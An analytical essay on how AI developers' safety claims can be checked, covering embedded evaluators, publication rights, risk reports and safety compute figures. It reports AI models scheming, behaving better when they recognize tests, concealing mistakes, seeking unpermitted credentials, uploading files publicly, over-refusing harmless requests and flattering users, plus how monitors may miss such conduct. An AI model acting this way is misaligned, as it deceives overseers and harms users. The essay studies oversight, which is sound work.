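METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), and tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. OpenAI acknowledged, in a passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that a reliable judgment would require testing the final version and fine-tuning by ARC itself. METR later explained that it had only piloted informal procedures with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, and had no formal arrangements or commitments about access. It wanted to correct the belief that it officially oversaw the leading developers and would warn the public of anything alarming. While people believed this, developers could get credit for audits that nobody had carried out.

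Outside testing before release has since become more routine. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. Outsiders tested GPT-5 for, among other things, the ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers and hack into computers. METR and Apollo Research both tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. Apollo's *Scheming research* describes how Apollo looked for deception and sabotage and compared the model with pre-release checkpoints.

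Customers learn something from such tests about the model they will use, but usually nothing about more powerful models that a developer keeps for its own staff. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers some of these internal models. Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw chain of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer and one public report. Each developer decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose.

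METR also reviews what developers write about themselves. METR (2025) examined a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic's evidence included capability tests, an alignment audit and the observed behavior of deployed models, and much of it appeared in the public version. METR considered this much closer to the outside scrutiny it hoped to see.

A later review was far more critical. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the sample size, the way Anthropic framed the questions, and earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It also thought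 Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's argument depended heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and the survey itself. Readers therefore could not check all of the argument. METR had seen some of the evidence through other projects with Anthropic, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

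### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI both said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish independently. But according to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, because they worried that published findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

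A week later, on October 15, Anthropic set out three tiers of access for evaluators, according to Reuters. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may redact some passages. Those in the third tier have similar publication rights and access much like an employee's.

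METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have office space and computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague, and that the company may reveal details of a model's architecture if an internal review finds them important enough. METR employees who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing.

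Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. Such a complaint would give customers good reason to distrust the published version, so Anthropic has an incentive to redact sparingly.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. Faculty, whose parent company Accenture is a major business partner of Anthropic, has more limited access and publication rights than METR. A customer who hears that independent evaluators have examined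 Anthropic's models should therefore ask which evaluators did so and what tier they are in.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Banks, for example, cannot choose to stop having examiners. The number of people also differs. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and wants their number to grow as the models become more capable.

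Krell is probably right that six people will miss a lot, but they can influence behavior without reading everything. If they examined one project in ten, chosen without warning, every project team would have some reason to keep good records.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI had already tried a more restrictive arrangement. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so.

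On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside organizations Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that evaluates models, and Goodfire is a company that specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. The claims, as quoted by Mowshowitz, are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports, including an account of the questions it could not assess.

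Apollo also accepted an unusual restriction. It can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo would have to find this in the records or persuade OpenAI to confirm it. If it could do neither, Apollo could report OpenAI's refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it could not publish what the engineer said.

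METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model tries many tasks and receives rewards for success. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access and can study checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges that this assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

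Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot beginning in early December. Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task. They will see selected tests, many records of earlier runs, and the raw chain of thought of a handful of models, at least one of them internal. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Results are unlikely to appear before mid-January 2027.

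Goodfire's work is less like an evaluation. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives customers less evidence than an assessment designed for the public.

| | Anthropic's arrangement with METR | OpenAI's pilots |
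|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | six METR employees | staff from four organizations, including six from Apollo |
| Access | roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | different for each organization, and OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Main gaps | customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | internal Slack messages, and anything OpenAI declines to share |
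| Control over findings | no veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Redactions | narrow categories, which METR may challenge publicly | confidential information, though Apollo and Transluce may say how the cuts affect their conclusions |

### Altman's pledge of employee-like access

In September, after Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The November pilots do not provide that access, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

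In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can point out what evaluators have missed.

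Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that the company has the final say over much of what evaluators can investigate and sets different terms for each. This makes their reports harder to compare. If Apollo finds a problem and Transluce doesn't, for example, that may be because OpenAI showed them different things.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It said it expects to deepen these relationships and help establish best practices, and pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said assessors will have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are testing.

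This is partly true. Raw reasoning and records from an enormous training run are much better evidence than a finished chatbot's answers, and few outsiders had seen either before 2026. But the lack of an industry standard does not explain the gap between the pilots and Altman's pledge, because the pledge already used what an employee can see as its standard. The field also has some rules. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

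OpenAI may still keep the pledge later. The company and Transluce both intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. For now, customers should treat employee-like access at OpenAI as a promise, because it has agreed only to narrower pilots.

The timing also weakens the pilots as evidence that OpenAI is careful, because even a careless developer under the same pressure would want to be seen inviting outsiders in. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI said the pilots supported its commitments under the White House Accord. In the same week, California sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

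### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 8, 2026, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before, published a letter to the company's safety leadership. They urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that the dismissals were frightening their former colleagues.

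KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports very different accounts from the two sides. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

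Korbak suspects another reason for the firings. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. He also wrote that talking to METR had been his job.

OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company says the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described and denies ever firing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told NPR that the misconduct went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. Outsiders cannot check this because the company generally keeps the details of employment matters private.

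Public reactions don't show which account is true either. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, while people at OpenAI did not comment. Employees might stay silent because they are afraid, or because they know confidential facts that support the company. Both accounts could also be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator.

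Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than six weeks later, so his worst fear has not come true. The damage to interviews may be harder to see. An engineer who has noticed a failure in a monitoring system now has to consider whether telling an evaluator could get her fired. OpenAI could reduce that fear by giving employees written rules about what they may tell evaluators, and by letting evaluators report any interview the company refuses.

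### METR's assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic

Anthropic has already given METR deep access for one major assessment, which ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic's use of AI in its own research was speeding up the development of more capable models. If it was, dangerous abilities could appear sooner than the rest of the world expected. METR published its report on November 5.

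METR's public report, excerpted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes its access to Anthropic in general terms. The evaluators received test scores for unreleased models, data on the computing power used in training, records of how efficiently the company trained its models, internal surveys, and counts of the code staff produced. They interviewed about 15 key employees on an agreed range of topics and worked closely with two of Anthropic's experts on the subject. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information because it considered it too sensitive.

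METR based its main estimate on an index that combines models' scores on many tests. The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made roughly two years of progress at the old rate in one year. After considering the other evidence, METR concluded that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, although a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

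METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's very uncertain estimate of that share as about 80 percent. If the pace has doubled, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Researchers used AI mainly as an assistant and had not handed their work over to it. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this view, which had changed several times during the assessment.

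Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls. Users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. An outsider who could only interview people might have reported a figure much closer to 12 than to 2.

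The findings were awkward for Anthropic in some ways. In September, while METR was collecting its data, Amodei had called on the industry to slow down, and the report appeared while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of the report and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's conclusion also supported its objection in May that Anthropic had neglected the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

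Still, the assessment is only a moderate test of whether Anthropic will tolerate bad news, because investors might be pleased to learn that the company's models are improving twice as fast. Anthropic had itself reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Haiku 5.5, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A public finding that its monitoring had failed, or that a model was unsafe to release, would be a harder test. The May review comes closer, because METR openly said that Anthropic's own case was inadequate.

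Anthropic also had much more power over this report than its third tier allows. It could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the 100-page version. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

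His argument is reasonable for a report on how to speed up AI research, where the best evidence could also serve as instructions. METR could publish its conclusions, reveal that Anthropic had redacted the report, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. But readers had to trust METR's judgment more than METR thought ideal. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

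McCandlish said that this project was separate from the embedded program and began well before it. The report therefore shows that Anthropic will let an evaluator publish an uncomfortable conclusion, but it does not show how Anthropic will use the narrower redaction rights it announced in October.

### Why the right to publish matters more than access

Suppose half of all developers are careful. An evaluator with deep access finds a serious problem at 90 of 100 careless developers and, through bad luck or error, at 5 of 100 careful ones. An evaluator with shallow access finds one at only 40 of 100 careless developers and at 5 of 100 careful ones. The table shows how confident a customer should be that a developer is careful after reading the evaluator's report.

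| Evaluator's access | Who controls the report | After a favorable report | After a critical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | the evaluator | 61% | 11% |
| Deep | the evaluator | 90% | 5% |
| Deep | the developer | 50% | no critical report appears |

When a developer can rewrite an evaluator's report, it removes whatever it dislikes, so every report is favorable and customers learn nothing. Customers learn more from a shallow test that is reported honestly than from a thorough investigation that the developer can rewrite. Deep access becomes valuable to them once the evaluator controls the findings.

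A developer that can only block a whole report has less power, because customers may become suspicious if no report appears. But a careful developer might also block a report to protect trade secrets. If both types of developer withheld all critical reports and, for that reason, half of the favorable ones, a customer who saw no report from the deep evaluator should estimate a 36 percent chance that the developer was careful. A published critical report would have lowered that estimate to 5 percent.

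Publication rights also affect which developers will admit evaluators. Suppose customers' trust is worth $100 million, as in the earlier examples, and hosting evaluators costs any developer $20 million. If the evaluators can publish freely, a careless developer has a 10 percent chance of a favorable report, worth $10 million on average, so it is better off keeping evaluators out. A careful developer gains about $75 million on average after hosting costs. If the developer controls the report, both types gain $80 million as long as customers believe the report, so both will invite evaluators.

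Real agreements fall between these extremes. Anthropic's third tier gives the evaluator nearly full control, apart from the narrow redactions. Transluce can criticize OpenAI's released models but can't publish what it finds about internal ones, so customers should draw no conclusion about the internal models from a favorable report. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That may lead to real improvements, but customers won't be able to tell whether it has.

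The value of a heavily redacted report depends on the evaluator's reputation. METR has reason to protect its reputation, because its conclusions would be worthless without it. It also has some reason to avoid a complete break with developers, because donations can't replace access to the newest models. METR takes no money from developers, but companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

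### When models recognize tests

Even an evaluator with excellent access and complete freedom to publish may get misleading results if a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real tasks, but recognizes 90 percent of tests and never misbehaves in those. In 1,000 tests, the evaluator would see about 2 cases of misbehavior, although the model would misbehave about 20 times in 1,000 real tasks. Running 100,000 tests would not correct the error, because the measured rate would stay near 0.2 percent instead of 2 percent.

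This can also make safety training look more effective than it is. OpenAI and Apollo tested models from several developers for "scheming", in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports behavior consistent with scheming in these controlled tests. A new training method reduced covert actions by a factor of up to 30, but the researchers warned that the models' awareness of their situation could confound the results, as AiNews' *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations* notes.

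In the most extreme case, a thirtyfold reduction could come entirely from the retrained model recognizing when it is being tested. The original model would have to recognize no tests and the retrained one about 97 percent of them, while both behaved the same in real use. It is much more likely that the training did some good and that test recognition exaggerated the effect, but no one can tell from the test scores alone how much of the improvement was real.

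Embedded evaluators can partly avoid the problem by studying what models did outside tests. Apollo's third claim concerns whether OpenAI's models have attempted subversion during internal use, and METR will examine records from a training run. A model may still suspect that people are watching it, but misbehavior during real work is harder to dismiss as an oddity of the test. Evaluators can also compare how a model acts when its chain of thought mentions a test and when it does not.

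That comparison works only if the chain of thought is readable and reflects how the model reached its decision. Korbak and his colleagues urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models this way, and OpenAI agreed that the whole industry needs to commit to doing so. If models' written reasoning stops being informative, evaluators will lose one of their best ways to tell good behavior from behavior meant for the test. They could still report what they found in specific records up to a given date, but a report of no problems would be weaker evidence of how the model would act in a rare, high-stakes situation that no test had reproduced.

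## Published research, system cards and safety spending figures

Developers also publish information about their own safety work. A research paper shows that a developer's staff can do useful safety research. In a system card, a developer describes a particular model's tests and their results, and others can sometimes check these claims. A spending figure shows how much the developer spent on safety work but not what the work achieved. Careless developers can produce all three, although some versions would be much harder for them to produce than others.

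### What a research paper shows

If a developer publishes a method for detecting when a model is lying, and outside researchers replicate the result, customers learn that the developer employs capable people and gave them time and computing power. But they still don't know whether the developer uses the method on the model they are paying for. It might have proved too slow for a product with millions of users, or the team might have tried it only on a small model. The developer could tell customers by listing in each system card the published methods it applied to that model and how much difference each one made.

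Publishing research also benefits developers in ways unrelated to customers' trust. Researchers often prefer employers who let them publish, and a good paper earns prestige with governments and journalists. Some safety research also improves the product. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior, partly for safety reasons, and the technique later helped turn language models into useful chatbots. If a research group costs $30 million a year and brings in recruits and product improvements worth $35 million, even a careless developer will pay for it. Customers therefore can't use the group's papers, even excellent ones, to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

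A paper is better evidence of safety work if a careless developer would have more to lose by publishing it than a careful one. Unfavorable results about the developer's own models qualify, because a careless developer would probably have more of them. Replicable methods and downloadable tools also qualify, since anyone can use them to run the same tests on the developer's other models. Details that could help someone sue the developer are riskier for a careless developer to publish, because it has more to hide. Information that helps rivals is weaker evidence, because a careful developer may lose just as much by publishing it.

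The number of papers is a poor measure of a developer's safety work. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams counted 80 papers relevant to safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. That count is now old, and any count depends on where researchers draw the line between safety and other work. It also leaves out unpublished research. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, acknowledge that much of the work on testing models' alignment happens inside companies, which publish it only after significant delays or not at all.

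### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its internal tests on models the other had already released. Both published their results on August 27. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Its main tool was a Claude-based agent that invented difficult situations and played the people in them. The agent started from 250 prompts, and the misuse scores came from roughly 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. Claude Opus 4 scored the transcripts, usually without a label showing which model had produced them. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores are not meaningful, because they depend on which situations the agent happened to explore. However,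 clear differences between models generally reflect differences in behavior.

The results were unflattering to both companies. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests when a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever sets up the model) encouraged them to. In one simulation, a 68-year-old widow was worried about volatility, and GPT-4.1 proposed moving her money into leveraged funds and cryptocurrency, which would have roughly tripled the adviser's fee revenue. Claude Opus 4 resisted more but showed many of the same behaviors. It was also one of the two models that most often encouraged simulated users who seemed to have delusions.

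OpenAI's o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best public models on most tests, but it was more likely to refuse harmless requests, doing so in about 4 percent of the extreme scenarios tested, compared with less than 1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. The results for o4-mini are less clear. Anthropic's summary of its findings rates o4-mini as level with or ahead of its own models overall, but the section on the auditing agent lists it among the models that did worse on many measures.

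Anthropic's praise for o3 is probably the most credible part of the exchange, because a company gains little by telling customers that a rival's model is at least as well aligned as its own. Its criticism of GPT-4.1 is slightly less credible because the two companies compete. But OpenAI could publish equally harsh findings about Claude, so each company had reason to be fair and perhaps gentle. They shared their results with each other before publication to avoid major misunderstandings.

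Neither company risked much. The models were already on sale through a public interface, where customers could run their own tests, and each company helped the other mainly by relaxing some safety filters. Anthropic didn't use the models' private reasoning or test any unreleased model. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it said was substantially better on problems such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily). A careless developer with a decent model on sale might well have accepted the same terms. Customers therefore learned more about the six models than about either company's hidden safety work.

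Anthropic's testing tools may be more useful than the scores. At the time of the exchange, Anthropic was also working to release its auditing agent and the materials for two sets of tests. Other developers and outside researchers could then run them on later Claude models and compare the results with Anthropic's claims.

### Admissions in risk reports

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page document, on August 14, 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about what the report means for cybersecurity, Anthropic disclosed an embarrassing eleven-month gap in a classifier, which is software that screens for dangerous material. The company had not noticed the gap earlier. It also retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons.

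Anthropic also raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) attributes the change to uncertainty. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) had described a similar risk from the company's deployed models as very low but not fully negligible.

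The classifier gap is better evidence than the new ratings. Anthropic decides what "low" means, and outsiders cannot easily show that "very low" would have been wrong. But a safeguard failing for eleven months is a specific event that regulators, customers and lawyers can ask about.

Whether such an admission should reassure customers depends on who usually makes one. Suppose a serious safeguard fails at 20 of 100 careful developers and 60 of 100 careless ones. Eighteen of those 20 careful developers find the failure and admit it, but only 3 of the 60 careless ones admit it, because most never look and some of those that look keep quiet.

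| What customers see | Careful developers | Careless developers | Chance that the developer is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer admits a failure | 18 | 3 | 86% |
| The developer admits nothing | 82 | 97 | 46% |
| A journalist exposes a failure that the developer had not admitted | 2 | 57 | 3% |

The last row assumes that journalists are equally likely to expose any hidden failure. On these figures, the same failure greatly raises customers' confidence in a developer that volunteers it and almost destroys their confidence in one that hides it and is exposed. But if customers abandon every developer that admits a failure, careful developers will stop publishing their failures and customers will lose that information.

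Anthropic's case is less clear-cut than the example because a very careful developer would have noticed the gap much sooner. Anthropic also had reasons to disclose the gap that had little to do with impressing customers. California forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an outside organization was due to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. The admission is good evidence that Anthropic reports failures once it finds them, though it also provides some evidence that finding them can take a long time.

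Other claims in the report became easier to check later. Benzinga reports that Anthropic believed AI assistance had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's November estimates imply that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. METR measured something slightly different and was very uncertain about AI's share of the acceleration, but its estimates are consistent with Anthropic's claim.

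A risk report can also cover models that customers will never see a system card for. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased "Model 2" scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic's report described the situation on July 15, a month before publication, which he considers quite a long delay at the current pace of development.

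Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents from the preceding six months. Among other things, its models had concealed mistakes, sought credentials they had no permission to use and uploaded files to the public internet. OpenAI also published a framework for reporting such incidents in future. These disclosures could help rivals and litigants, so they carried more risk for OpenAI than a general statement about transparency. But OpenAI chose which incidents to describe, and no industry-wide standard defined what it had to report. Two months later, California alleged 80 incidents in its lawsuit against the company. The two counts may use different definitions and periods, and no court has yet tested the state's allegations, but there may have been more than six incidents.

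Developers can also admit that they are behind schedule. In its public safety roadmap, Anthropic moved the target date for the first phase of its "moonshot" research projects from May 15 to September 30, 2026, because it had decided to put the staff and money into another safety goal first. It added that early discussions had made it skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. Outsiders could see the delay because Anthropic had published the original date. They could not have detected one if it had promised only to "continue investing in safety".

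### Late and missing system cards

A system card can help customers choose a model only if they can read it before they commit. Google began offering Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In tests that summer, Anthropic found GPT-4.1 more willing to help with harmful requests than expected, which is the kind of result customers might look for in a system card.

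A system card may be late for many innocent reasons, such as a slow legal review or a last-minute change to the model. Customers can learn more from the delay if the developer had promised to publish the card at release, because they then know what is missing. They can learn much less from a missing card if the developer chooses which models get one.

### Anthropic's 6 percent figure

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced regular figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. For research that AI carried out, the share was about 12 percent. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a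 quarter of work building its next AI models*, Anthropic called both figures conservative because when computing power advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work.

Some news reports changed the meaning of these figures. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring, and Scripps News reported much the same. But the figures are shares of the computing power used for research, not of everything Anthropic runs, and monitoring is only one kind of safety work. The two numbers also do not form a range, because the 12 percent applies only to research carried out by AI, which is part of the research the 6 percent covers. If AI carried out a fifth of the research, measured by computing power, safety's share of the rest would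 be 4.5 percent.

Safety spending figures depend heavily on how safety work is defined. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, so that outsiders could verify a slowdown. In its example, an invented company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research, 4 percent for other research, 4 percent for classifiers that check for misuse and 21 percent for serving customers, while 7 percent sits idle. The table counts all of the "other research" as safety work.

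| What counts as safety work | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| other research | all computing power | 4% |
| other research | all research | 6% |
| other research and misuse classifiers | all computing power | 8% |
| other research and the tenth of capabilities research that also helps safety | all research | 15% |

The company could therefore report anything from 4 to 15 percent without changing its behavior or inventing a number. Anthropic counts work evenly balanced between safety and capabilities as capability work, which lowers its figure and makes it more believable than one from a company that counted such work as safety. Dividing by research computing power alone, rather than by all computing power, raises the figure unless a large share of the rest also goes to safety.

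Someone at the company still has to decide what each project mainly achieves. A tool for seeing what happens inside a model might help one team find deception and another fix a failing training run. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, argue that the boundary around capabilities work is too fuzzy to classify every project correctly, and that companies may reframe their work to keep it from being counted as capabilities research. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let capabilities research go uncounted. Anthropic's treatment of work split evenly between safety and capabilities follows the same principle, but a project that its managers judge to be 55 percent about safety could still count as safety work.

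A single week is also a small sample, because one large safety experiment could double the share and a big training run could halve it. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company did not count as capabilities work. Outsiders could then judge whether the labels were reasonable.

Computing power is only part of what safety work costs. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research relies more on human expertise. A team of 50 people who interview engineers and review security plans may use hardly any computing power. The percentage also doesn't show how much money is spent. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure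 in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research, a 6 percent share would be about $300 million a quarter. A much smaller developer could report 20 percent and still spend far less.

Even an exact figure would not show whether the work succeeded. The oversight figures that Anthropic published at the same time seem closer to a result. Its monitoring system blocked over 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions its research and engineering agents made in August, or about one in 47,000. But a rate that low could mean either that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed many violations. Customers would learn more if Anthropic secretly planted known violations and published the share that the monitor caught.

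Comparisons with other developers are not yet possible. Anthropic says that other companies could publish similar measurements, but it acknowledges that there is no standard method. The nearest equivalent is probably OpenAI's 20 percent pledge to its superalignment team. That pledge concerned future spending and used a different denominator, so comparing it with Anthropic's 6 percent does not show how much each company cared about safety.

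Anthropic published its figure in a blog post, where an error would bring little more than embarrassment. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the draft of Anthropic's share prospectus did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research. Investors could sue over a false statement in that document. Dean and Larsen want companies to start by reporting such figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later to include them in financial disclosures or other documents with serious penalties for misreporting.

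They also want an outside auditor to check the company's records, because a company could hide capabilities research by mislabeling it or running it on computers outside the reported total. With extra safeguards, they think the error could be kept to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That might be accurate enough to confirm a slowdown like the one in their example, where capabilities research falls from 66 percent of a company's computing power to 20 percent. But if the error is in percentage points, it would be as large as Anthropic's whole safety share. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor these measurements, and the evaluators could look directly at the projects it had labeled as safety work.

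## Delayed releases and training pauses

A developer that holds back a finished model gives up sales and lets rivals catch up. This is good evidence of care only if outsiders can verify the delay, the developer could have avoided it, and a careless developer would have lost more by it. A delay looks like the purest costly signal because an unreleased model seems to bring in nothing, while published research can attract recruits and an audit can win business customers. Anthropic sent a similar signal when it turned down a lucrative contract over terms that the US military wanted.

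### Why the way a delay ends matters more than its length

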